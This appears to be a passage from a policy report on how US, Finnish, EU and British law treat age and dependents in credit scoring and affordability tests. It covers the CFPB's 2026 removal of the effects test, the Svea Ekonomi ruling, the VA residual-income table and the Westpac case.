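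Requiring lenders to compare their model with one that omits age would address much of the case against the rule. It would take little extra work, since lenders already have to validate their models, and it would expose any lender that deducted 20 points for age when the data supported deducting two.

### Telephone listings and the effects test

One way regulators have dealt with proxies is to ban a particular variable. Regulation B has long barred lenders from considering whether an applicant for consumer credit has a telephone listing in their own name. Directories commonly listed a couple's number under the husband's name, so a scorecard that gave points for a listing put wives at a disadvantage. Lenders may still consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone, which provides most of the same useful information without the part that correlated with sex.

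A ban like this is easy to follow and to check, but it works only for proxies that a regulator has already noticed. Regulation B contains no equivalent for age. (It does have specific rules on part-time income and on statistics about who will have children, which matter in the mortgage cases about parental leave.)

The other way is a general test of a variable's effects. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test" that the Supreme Court had developed for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company in that case had required a high-school diploma or test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more black workers than white ones and had no proven connection with doing the work. In lending, the test had three steps:

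1. The applicant showed that a neutral practice fell disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender showed that the practice met a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant could still win by showing that a less harmful practice would meet the need as well.

A lending practice could be challenged without proof that the lender meant to discriminate. The commentary on credit scoring specifically warned lenders that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged this way.

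### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that deleted the effects test. Regulation B now states that the test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB also removed the warning from the commentary on credit scoring.

A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and was designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that characteristic. An applicant therefore has to show both that the criterion functions as a proxy and why the lender used it.

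The length of a credit history illustrates the difference. Suppose a lender uses the average age of an applicant's accounts in its credit score. Under the effects test, young applicants could have used the Federal Reserve Board's study to show that this hurt them, and the lender could have used the same study to show that account age predicts default in its own right. The applicants would then have needed an alternative that worked as well. Dropping the variable would probably have failed because it would have made the score somewhat less accurate. Adding rent payments or bank transactions would have been more promising, though the applicants would have needed evidence that it worked for that lender's loans.

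Account age would probably have survived the effects test, but the test gave lenders a reason to look for better data. Under the present rule, a lender may lawfully score account age to predict default, however many young people it turns away and however good the alternatives are.

The two tests differ most when a practice is harsher than it needs to be:

| What the lender does | Under the effects test | Under the present rule |
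|---|---|---|
| Scores account age because it predicts default, with no equally good alternative | Lawful | Lawful |
| Requires ten years of credit history when three would predict default as well | Probably unlawful | Lawful, unless the aim is to exclude the young |
| Tells loan officers to require ten years in order to keep out people under 28 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Trains a model that combines harmless inputs into a close substitute for age, without intending to | Depends on business need and alternatives | Lawful |

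A lender using a sound scoring system is allowed to score youth itself, so it is hard to see why deliberately scoring a proxy for youth would be worse. The ban on intentional proxies therefore matters to young people mainly when loan officers make the decision.

Older applicants have more to lose from the change. A lender may not deduct points because someone is 70, but it may deduct them for a short credit history, which Martin's witnesses who had paid cash all their lives would have. Before July 2026, they could have asked the lender to justify the deduction. Now they would have to prove that the lender adopted the criterion to disadvantage older people.

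The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFPB that evidence of discriminatory intent is often impossible to get even when the harm is plain. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed out that machine learning hides the factors that lead to discrimination. A lender cannot intend to use a proxy if nobody there knows that the model has combined its inputs into one.

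It is unclear whether a lender discriminates intentionally if it tests its model, finds that one input works mainly as a proxy for age, and keeps that input because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the credit rule the same way, this lender would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical gaps alone do not prove intentional discrimination, but it declined, leaving courts to decide what evidence is enough.

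### The argument over the Act's wording

The CFPB's main reason for the change is the text of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" age and other traits. The Supreme Court has usually found liability for disparate impact where a statute mentions the consequences of an action. Federal law on age discrimination in employment, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the justices agreed that another paragraph of that law, which simply forbids discrimination because of age, does not cover disparate impact. The CFPB considers the credit statute similar to that paragraph.

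Critics reply that Congress wrote the credit statute with *Griggs* in mind. In a report on the 1976 amendments, a Senate committee wrote that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC adds that regulators of both parties followed this reading for fifty years. The CFPB answers that a committee report is not law and that the Board had relied on the report alone.

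The critics have a stronger precedent in a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the Fair Housing Act. That act's section on home loans also lacks any wording about effects, yet the Court read it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB responds that the Court had other evidence, including an exemption for property appraisers that would have been pointless if the statute covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute's exceptions provide no such evidence. The exception for age, for instance, protects a lender that uses age openly, so it would have a purpose even if the statute covered only intentional discrimination.

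Another argument is that the Act requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. This suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intention comes in degrees. A simpler reply is that the Act also requires lenders to send notices, which they can fail to do by mistake.

Courts have not settled whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The CFPB says that neither of the first two analysed the Act's text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of their decisions on other grounds.

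The CFPB also argues that, under an effects test, lenders trying to avoid liability may start taking protected traits into account or shelve new methods that would have widened access to credit. It sees a constitutional problem if lenders balance outcomes by race. The American Bankers Association supported the change, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* quotes it as saying the new framework will "discourage arbitrary government enforcement".

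The concern that an effects test might lead lenders to consider a protected trait is much weaker for age than for race, because the Act already allows lenders to consider age in scoring. In its constitutional argument, the CFPB names race, national origin and sex, but not age.

Age was marginal to the debate. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most of the groups and officials who commented opposed the change. The CFPB's summary of the people opponents expected to suffer lists women, several racial and ethnic groups, people on public assistance and people who had exercised their consumer rights, but not the young or the old.

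### The lawsuits

The CFPB's reading does not bind the courts, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An applicant can still sue under the Act over a neutral practice, but has to persuade the judge that the CFPB is wrong. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's client guide, it is unclear whether courts will accept the new interpretation.

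Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in Washington, DC, arguing that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments, failed to analyse the costs and benefits properly and had no validly appointed head. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October 2026 in the federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge the end of the effects test, the limits on special purpose programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase'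 Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as widening the legal battle. On 3 December, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* still carried the amended text.

### State laws that still count effects

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims in mortgage lending, but it covers only race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and families with children, not age. A 24-year-old or 70-year-old who challenges a neutral lending rule as age discrimination must therefore establish that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, or turn to state law.

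Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination. NCLC describes those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

New Jersey has gone furthest in specifying what lenders must do. Its civil rights agency adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association says in its complaint that state officials have named credit history and minimum income among the practices the rule covers (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Officials have also said that the rule's provisions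 on automated decisions apply to lending.

The complaint objects in particular that the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures without studying the lender's own applicants, and that it makes home lenders prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved their aim. Under the old federal test, the applicant had to find such a method. In a dispute over account age, a New Jersey mortgage lender might therefore have to show that adding rent payments would not have worked as well. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to make race-based decisions, which federal law forbids, and that federal law overrides the rule.

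State law can protect borrowers against an age proxy only where the statute covers age in lending, and the protected groups vary by state. Even so, national lenders have a reason to keep testing their models for disparate impact. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because state officials and private plaintiffs could still bring such claims.

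## Finland's ruling on a score that used age, and the European rules since

US law lets a lender use age in a credit score if the scoring system is statistically sound. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender that scored applicants by age, sex, first language and place of residence, mainly because the lender had not looked at the applicant's own finances. EU law has since moved somewhat closer to the tribunal's view, but it does not ban age from credit scores or say how lenders should treat dependents. Britain gave financial firms an exception that lets them use age.

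### A refusal over building materials

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in a rural area and wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults in the company's own records or in the credit file it checked. The company did not ask about his income, and based his score on his age, sex, mother tongue and address.

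The scoring system used population statistics to calculate the percentage of each group with a bad credit record. Members of groups with higher percentages received fewer points, so men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) reports that the man was in the age band from 31 to 40 and would have passed if he had been 51 or over. He would also have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, with everything else unchanged. The system scored place of residence using a grid of areas. His area had too few people to produce a statistically significant figure, and the system gave him the lowest score for it. An average score would have been easier to defend when there was no information about an area.

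A more basic weakness of the method was that a group's rate of bad credit records doesn't show how likely its members with clean records are to default. Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women have a bad record. Once a lender has checked a man's file and found it clean, it knows he is not one of the 10%. Men with clean records might still default more often than women with clean records, but the lender would need its own repayment data to show that. A regression would adjust for overlap between traits, but the published descriptions suggest that the lender awarded points for one trait at a time, so it could have counted the same difference twice. For example, if an area had a high rate of bad records because many of its residents were young, a young person there would lose points for both age and address.

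### Why the lender lost

Svea Ekonomi first told the man it did not have to justify its decision. It then said it had used a statistical rating, and agreed that such a rating might seem unfair to someone whose situation was different. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and, after failing to settle the case, took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

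Finland's Non-Discrimination Act (English text on Finlex) lists age as a protected trait. The Act allows different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. The company relied on this exception. It also gave economic reasons, according to the Ombudsman's statement carried by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

The tribunal accepted that lending is a business run for profit and that the law requires lenders to investigate creditworthiness. But it held that the law requires them to assess the individual applicant's "credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender could not replace this assessment with a model based solely on how other people had behaved. The company had therefore relied on a legal duty that it had not carried out. The tribunal said the company should have considered facts including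 the applicant's income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees and type of employment contract.

The tribunal also considered the traits separately. It agreed that European law prohibits using sex as an actuarial factor in financial services, following a 2011 judgment on insurance. It said that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. This is doubtful as a general claim, since default rates differ between areas, but it was a fair criticism of a score based on an area with no significant figure.

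Its position on age was less strict. It thought age might be a legitimate factor mainly for young applicants, but that age could not justify lowering the score of a man in his thirties. Dana, who is 24 in the invented example, might therefore have a weaker case than he did.

In decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the company from repeating the practice and attached a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, because it involved several protected traits in combination. The company said it would appeal but never did, so the decision is final.

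The company's representative told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, that granting credit always involves an overall assessment and that similar scoring was very common in the industry. The Ombudsman likewise said that other lenders appeared to score people without assessing their solvency individually. The claim about an overall assessment is harder to accept, because after the company checked the man for payment defaults and found none, it used only information about groups he belonged to.

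### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling makes more sense as a requirement to look at an applicant's own means and payment record before relying on the groups they belong to than as a ban on learning from other borrowers. Such a ban would rule out every credit score.

The word "solely" leaves undecided whether a lender may score income, debts and payment history and then deduct a few points for age. AlgorithmWatch interprets the decision as allowing lenders to use scores in granting credit only if the scores include the person's own credit history. A lender without that history could still calculate a score, but could not base its decision on the score alone. This reading would rule out Svea Ekonomi's method but allow a score that combines credit history with age. The tribunal's remarks about age suggest that the lender would still need a reason to deduct points from a 35-year-old.

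The tribunal was not asked about dependents, but the Finnish Act protects "family relationships", which EU lists of protected traits usually omit. A parent who lost points for having children could probably rely on that protection. A complaint about a lender that deducted the children's living costs would be weak, because the law requires lenders to check whether people can afford to repay.

### The upper age limit

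Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, a different official, dealt with the same company in 2019. GDPR Register reports that a customer asked why he could not buy supplies on credit, and Svea Ekonomi refused to explain because its automated process was a trade secret.

The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) is the official summary of the decision. The Ombudsman found that the company was applying an upper age limit. A categorical age limit did not meet the definition of credit information in Finnish law, because age alone does not describe people's solvency, willingness to pay or ability to deal with their commitments. The automated process did not take the applicant's financial position into account at all. The Ombudsman ordered the company to change its practice and to tell the applicant how the automated process worked, its role in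 the decision and its consequences for him. The company did not challenge the order.

The order concerned an eligibility rule, but the Ombudsman's reason would also apply to a score. If age alone gives no information about solvency, a lender needs another fact to connect the two, such as a pension that will be too small to cover the last instalments.

Such limits still occur in Europe. *Dėl galimos diskriminacijos amžiaus pagrindu atsisakant refinansuoti paskolą tyrimo* (2025), a decision by Lithuania's equality ombudsperson (Lygių galimybių kontrolieriaus tarnyba), records a complaint from a 76-year-old man whose loan the lender Savy.lt had refused to refinance. When he asked why, the company said it did not refinance loans for people over 75.

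Finnish lenders now have better information about individual applicants because a national register shows their income and existing credit. In its *Lausunto* (2021), the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman (Yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutettu) welcomed work on how the planned register might reduce discriminatory criteria. According to the *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, all the lenders it examined were using the register by 2025. Yet seven years after the tribunal's decision, some had never checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law. Some also left out essential living expenses when they calculated what a customer could repay. FIN-FSA relied on the lenders' own answers, so it may have missed other failures.

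### The second Consumer Credit Directive

Before 2023, EU law protected people much more against sex discrimination in services than against age discrimination. *The Latest Equality and Anti Discrimination Legal Developments* (Andreeva, 2023) lists a 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women, but only a 2008 proposal on age. Some countries, like Finland, had their own laws against age discrimination.

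The second Consumer Credit Directive partly fills that gap. Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). According to a European Parliament summary, the directive extends to loans below €200 and to buy-now-pay-later products, which are similar to the credit the Finnish man wanted. It does not cover mortgages.

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting credit do not discriminate on any ground referred to in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 lists age, sex, language, disability and other grounds, but not dependents or caregiving. Because the list begins with "such as", a parent could argue that it also covers family status, but the directive does not settle the point.

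Lenders may still offer different conditions of access if these are "duly justified by objective criteria". They need this exception because Article 21 also lists property, and lenders must be able to consider what an applicant owns. The exception is harder to apply to age. A lender might argue that repayment records are objective and justify lower scores for the young. An applicant might reply that the lender must first try income and savings, and explain what age adds. The directive does not settle this, and national courts have had only two weeks to apply the new rules.

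Sargeant and Magnusson offer one way to make the question more precise, although they developed it for UK law. They start from a model's error:

error = predicted chance of default − true chance of default

Among people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as income, employment and debts, they want the average error to be the same for every protected group. Suppose two such groups of applicants differ only in age:

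| | True chance of default | Model that scores age | Model that ignores age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-year-olds | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| 45-year-olds | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The first model overestimates the risk of the 24-year-olds by three points and is right about the others. The second underestimates the younger group's risk by one point and overestimates the older group's by one. Both fail the test, but a model that used age accurately and predicted 6% and 4% would pass.

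This test would catch a lender that took 20 points from Dana when its data supported two, but not one whose deduction was accurate, so it doesn't address the objection that using age is wrong in principle. Sargeant and Magnusson themselves point out that a ban on direct discrimination can forbid worse treatment even where the difference in risk is real. The test is also hard to carry out because nobody observes a person's true chance of default. For each age, a lender can only compare its predictions with whether the applicants it accepted later defaulted.

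The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 18* (2023) requires lenders to assess each consumer's creditworthiness thoroughly, in the consumer's interest, using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A lender may grant credit only if the consumer is likely to meet the obligations, and it may not rely exclusively on credit history. Svea Ekonomi's method would not meet these requirements because it left out income and expenses.

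Article 18 mentions neither age nor dependents. The Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman's reasoning makes it doubtful that age counts as a financial or economic circumstance, though age may help a lender judge how long a salary will last. The case for considering dependents is clearer, because children cost money and a lender that ignored them could hardly claim to have assessed expenses thoroughly. But the article sets no expense amount per child, and it does not support lowering an applicant's score further because other parents defaulted.

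Caregiving raises a separate difficulty because data about it can reveal someone's health. Article 18 bars lenders from using the special categories of data in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which include health but not age or number of children. A lender could count a €300 monthly bill for a carer as an expense. It would be much more likely to breach Article 18 if it recorded that the applicant's father had dementia, or let a model infer this from payments to a clinic.

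The directive also lets refused applicants ask for a clear explanation, give their own view to a person and have the decision reviewed if the lender used automated processing. Under the directive's preamble (Council of the EU, 2023), lenders should also tell consumers when they have used automated processing to personalise the price of a loan. Customers would then know that the price was personalised, but not necessarily that their age had raised it.

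### Two rulings on the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman had already applied the article to Svea Ekonomi's online credit service. It was less clear whether the article covered a credit bureau that only sold a score.

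In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. A lender had refused a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from the bureau SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's decision counted, the bureau could avoid the rules, and the lender would often be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

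The judgment did not bar bureaus from supplying scores to banks in their existing form, though *Legal Shift* (2023), an analysis by the consultancy Advisense, considered what would happen if they could no longer do so. A bureau can rely on an exception, or a lender can give the score less weight and have a person make a real decision. It would not be enough for a bank employee to simply follow the score.

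In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

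An explanation of that kind would expose direct use of age. Dana could learn that she would have passed at 45, just as the Finnish man learned what he would have scored at 51. It would work less well if the lender used a proxy for age, such as the age of her oldest credit card. The lender could truthfully tell her that an older card would have helped, but she would have to connect that with her own age herself.

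Neither ruling restricts the use of age or dependents as such, and the GDPR does not class either as special category data. Its principles do require personal data to be relevant and limited to what is necessary, so a lender would struggle to defend collecting the number of an applicant's children if it did nothing to improve the score's predictions. The GDPR does not set a minimum for that improvement.

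### Whether SCHUFA's new score uses age

SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves. SCHUFA says age is not one of the twelve criteria, though a SCHUFA information sheet lists dates of birth among the data the company processes.

The score does use the age of the oldest credit card, so age can still affect it through a proxy. In complaints collected by the consumer federation vzbv (2026), people also objected that moving home, changing providers or having no loans seemed to lower their scores. Several thought the score favoured people with settled lives over people making a new start. Young adults move often and have had little time to borrow. The same can be true, at any age, of people leaving a marriage or returning to work after years of caring for someone.

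SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new score, and it expects about 50% to have switched by the end of 2026. An applicant may therefore look up a good new score and still face a decision based on an old one.

Accounts conflict on whether the older scores used age and sex. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* says that German bureaus, including SCHUFA, calculate scores from payment behaviour and from personal data such as address, age and sex. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, lists age, sex and marital status among the data that supposedly do not affect SCHUFA's decision, but says the length of credit relationships does. The published criteria cover only the new score, so they do not resolve this conflict.

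Publishing the criteria does not answer the objection that scores judge people by others' behaviour. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, complained in a parliamentary question that people's ratings could change under the new system although their payment behaviour had not. This is bound to happen when a bureau replaces a model, since the new one weighs the same facts differently, but it does show how much of a rating comes from the model.

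### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

From that date, developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take steps to prevent them. They will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it properly. Lenders will have to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use such a system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask what role the AI system played in it.

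The Act's preamble lists age among the historical patterns of discrimination that credit scoring might perpetuate. The Act does not prohibit age as an input, set a maximum gap between age groups, or specifically address the scoring of dependents. A developer might test a model on age and conclude that the difference in approval rates between age groups reflects real risk. Whether that justifies the difference will depend largely on how courts interpret the Consumer Credit Directive's exception for objective criteria.

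The duty to look for bias is nevertheless useful for age, because lenders usually have their customers' dates of birth. They can compare a score's errors for people aged 24, 45 and 70 without the special permission that the law requires for data on ethnic origin or health. Few lenders could run the same check on carers without first asking customers whether they are carers.

Two limits will reduce the Act's effect. Its duties will generally not apply to models already in use before the deadline until their design changes significantly. Some traditional scorecards may also not count as AI, even though they can penalise age as heavily as a machine-learning model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines put some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of AI, so lenders could argue that their scorecards are exempt.

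### Britain's exception for age

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits businesses in Great Britain from discriminating against adult customers because of age. Since October 2012, Schedule 3 has exempted "anything in connection with the provision of a financial service", and it defines financial services to include credit. A firm that considers a customer's age when assessing risk must use information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source "on which it is reasonable to rely".

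The official reason was that age is a key risk factor. Sargeant and Magnusson quote an explanation that includes medical conditions, the ability to drive, the likelihood of an insurance claim and the ability to repay a loan. The case for using age is weaker in lending than in insurance. Age is hard to replace when an insurer predicts illness, but a lender can look at income, debts and payment history instead.

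British law is stricter than US law in some other respects. A lender's intention is irrelevant, and courts treat a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected trait as if it were the trait. For example, they have held that using a pension age that differed for men and women amounted to using sex. The age of a credit card corresponds only loosely to a person's age, so a challenge to its use would normally be a claim of indirect discrimination, and the financial services exception also blocks such claims about age.

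Even without the financial services exception, a lender could have defended its use of age. British law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, but it allows one for age if the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A court would then have asked whether the lender could have used something less discriminatory, such as a closer look at income. Under the exception, that question doesn't arise, so a lender with reliable repayment data can use age in its score even if age adds very little to what the lender already knows.

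Age UK, a charity for older people, was among those who thought the exception too broad. One problem is that customers seldom see the data a firm relies on, so they cannot tell whether it is relevant. The condition about reliable information also applies only where a firm assesses risk, so a lender that turned away everyone over 75 for convenience, without assessing risk, could argue that it needed no data at all. The exception also lacks the special protection that US law gives people aged 62 and over.

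The exception spares firms from justifying every age-related product in court, including accounts for students and savings plans for pensioners. It also lets lenders avoid cross-subsidies between age groups. But a narrower rule could have kept those products and still required a lender to show that age meaningfully improved its predictions.

The exception would have helped Svea Ekonomi with only one of its four variables, age. In Britain, the company might have defended deducting points for being under 51 if its statistics were reliable, but deducting points for being a man would still have been direct sex discrimination. The exception doesn't apply to dependents either. Having dependents is not a protected characteristic in Britain, but if a deduction for having children put women at a particular disadvantage, the lender would have to justify it as proportionate.

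## Dependents as a living cost: the Westpac case and the US veterans' loan table

Discrimination law covers dependents much less than age. Lenders still count them, most often as a cost in an affordability test rather than as a sign of unreliability in a credit score. An affordability test adds an expense for each child, which a large enough salary can cover, whereas a credit score that deducts points for having children does so regardless of the applicant's income.

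In both uses, lenders seldom know what a particular child costs, so they rely on surveys of what other households spend. A lender can therefore refuse a family a loan because of other households' spending.

### The veterans' residual-income test

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees part of lenders' losses on home loans to veterans, service members and some surviving spouses. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the programme backed more than 1.2 million mortgages worth $375 billion in 2020. Much of the checking of loan applications is automated, and Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, scheduled a new VA version of its underwriting software for August 2026.

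The rules appear in the eCFR's *Underwriting standards, processing procedures, lender responsibility, and lender certification*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. Lenders check every borrower against two standards. The debt-to-income ratio is the monthly housing payment plus long-term debts, divided by gross income, and it should not exceed 41%. It takes no account of family size. Residual income does:

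residual income = gross income − taxes − housing costs − long-term debts − work-related costs such as childcare

The lender compares the result with a table of what a household needs each month for everything else, such as food and clothing. These are the figures for loans of $80,000 or more:

| People in household | Northeast | Midwest and South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | $441 | $491 |
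| 2 | $755 | $738 | $823 |
| 3 | $909 | $889 | $990 |
| 4 | $1,025 | $1,003 | $1,117 |
| 5 | $1,062 | $1,039 | $1,158 |

A sixth and a seventh person add $80 each, and an eighth adds nothing. Some of the steps are odd, since in the South a fourth person adds $114, a fifth only $36, and a sixth $80.

Lenders must count everyone in the household, including a stepchild who is not legally the veteran's dependent. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Loan Guaranty* (1997), which proposed this wording, explained that the nature of the relationship does not matter. A grandmother who lives with the family counts as much as a child. Lenders may leave out a spouse who has a stable job but is not on the loan. They may also count fewer people if the household receives regular income that the calculation omits, such as child support.

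The regulation describes the ages of dependents as important, but the table has no column for age, so a toddler and a 16-year-old add the same amount. Age has the most effect through childcare, because lenders must find out the cost whenever a family would probably need childcare, and then deduct the actual amount.

### Two veterans with the same pay

Suppose Marcus and Elena are both single veterans in Texas who earn the same income, and each wants a $200,000 loan. Marcus has no children, and Elena has three.

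| Per month | Marcus | Elena |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Taxes | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Mortgage, property tax and insurance | −$1,650 | −$1,650 |
| Utilities and maintenance | −$250 | −$250 |
| Car loan | −$400 | −$400 |
| Childcare | $0 | −$1,300 |
| Residual income | $2,200 | $900 |
| Amount in the table | $441 | $1,003 |
| Margin | +$1,759 | −$103 |

Marcus passes easily and Elena falls short. Her three children raise the amount she needs by $562, or about $187 each, which she could have managed. The childcare bill is what puts her below the line. (The example gives both of them the same tax bill to keep the comparison simple. Elena would probably owe less, which might close a gap of $103.)

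The regulation's definition of the debt-to-income ratio does not mention childcare. Both borrowers have a ratio of 37% if the lender leaves childcare out, but Elena's rises to 61% if the lender treats it as a long-term obligation.

Elena's lender doesn't have to refuse her. If her ratio is 41% or less, a supervisor may approve the loan with specific written reasons, such as large savings or a continuing tax credit for childcare. The lender may also treat the household as three people if her former husband reliably pays enough child support to cover one child and the lender has not counted that money as income. The table's minimum would then be $889, and Elena would pass by $11.

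Family size also affects who can borrow above the usual 41% debt-to-income ratio. A lender may approve such a loan without a supervisor's review if the borrower's residual income is at least 20% above the table's figure, which means at least $529 for Marcus and $1,204 for Elena.

### A table from the 1990s

The VA took its figures from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a federal survey of what households buy. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Loan Guaranty* (1994) set the amount for four people in the South at $964. In 1997 the department proposed raising the whole table by 4%, which produced the $1,003 that lenders still use. Inside Mortgage Finance's *VA to Revisit Residual-Income Guidelines, Eyes New Rules in 2016* (2015) reported that the VA planned to publish new figures in 2016, but in July 2026 the regulation still contained the old ones.

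US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997. A household of four that needed $1,003 then would need about $2,000 now, so the test has become much easier to pass than its designers intended. It is very lenient about food but fairly strict about childcare, because lenders deduct what childcare costs today.

### How Westpac's system counted a family

Australian law forbids lenders from making a loan if the borrower probably could not repay it, or could repay it only with "substantial hardship". Lenders must first make reasonable inquiries about the borrower's finances and assess whether the loan would be unsuitable. In 2017 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator, sued the bank Westpac over how its computers made that assessment. Broker Daily reports that Westpac agreed in September 2018 to pay A$35 million to resolve the lawsuit, but the case went to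 trial the following May.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)* (2019) describes the system in detail. It covers 261,987 home loans that Westpac made between December 2011 and March 2015 after its software had conditionally approved them. Applicants filled in a form with separate lines for childcare fees, education, child maintenance and other spending. The software then applied more than 200 rules, including this one:

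monthly surplus = discounted income − (loan repayments + existing commitments + HEM + buffer)

The buffer allowed for higher interest rates. HEM, the Household Expenditure Measure, is a benchmark that the Melbourne Institute calculates from a national survey covering about 600 goods and services. It adds the median household's spending on basics, such as groceries and utilities, to the 25th percentile of spending on modest extras, such as restaurant meals and sports lessons. A quarter of households spend less than that amount on extras. HEM leaves out luxuries such as jewellery and overseas travel.

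HEM varies by location and household type. The judgment mentions households "with or without children" but does not give the amount added for each further child. The full measure also varies with income, but Westpac left that part out.

Existing commitments included child maintenance but not childcare or school fees. A father who paid his former wife A$1,000 a month for their children had the full amount deducted. If she applied for a loan herself while paying a nursery A$1,000 a month, the formula used only the benchmark for her type of household.

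Under a different rule, the software sent an application to a credit officer if declared living expenses, including childcare, exceeded 70% of take-home income. Suppose a couple take home A$8,000 a month and want a loan with monthly repayments of A$4,000, including the buffer. They pay A$500 a month on other debts, and the benchmark for their household is A$2,500, so the formula gives them a surplus of A$1,000. On the form they declare A$4,200 of living expenses, of which A$2,000 is nursery fees. That is 53% of their income, so neither rule stops the application, even though they would be A$700 short every month by their own figures.

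The same system also included a statistical score, based on facts about borrowers that were associated with default. Parents might have lost points there too, but the judge suppressed the details to prevent applicants from manipulating the system, and it is not publicly known whether dependents were an input.

### Why the regulator lost

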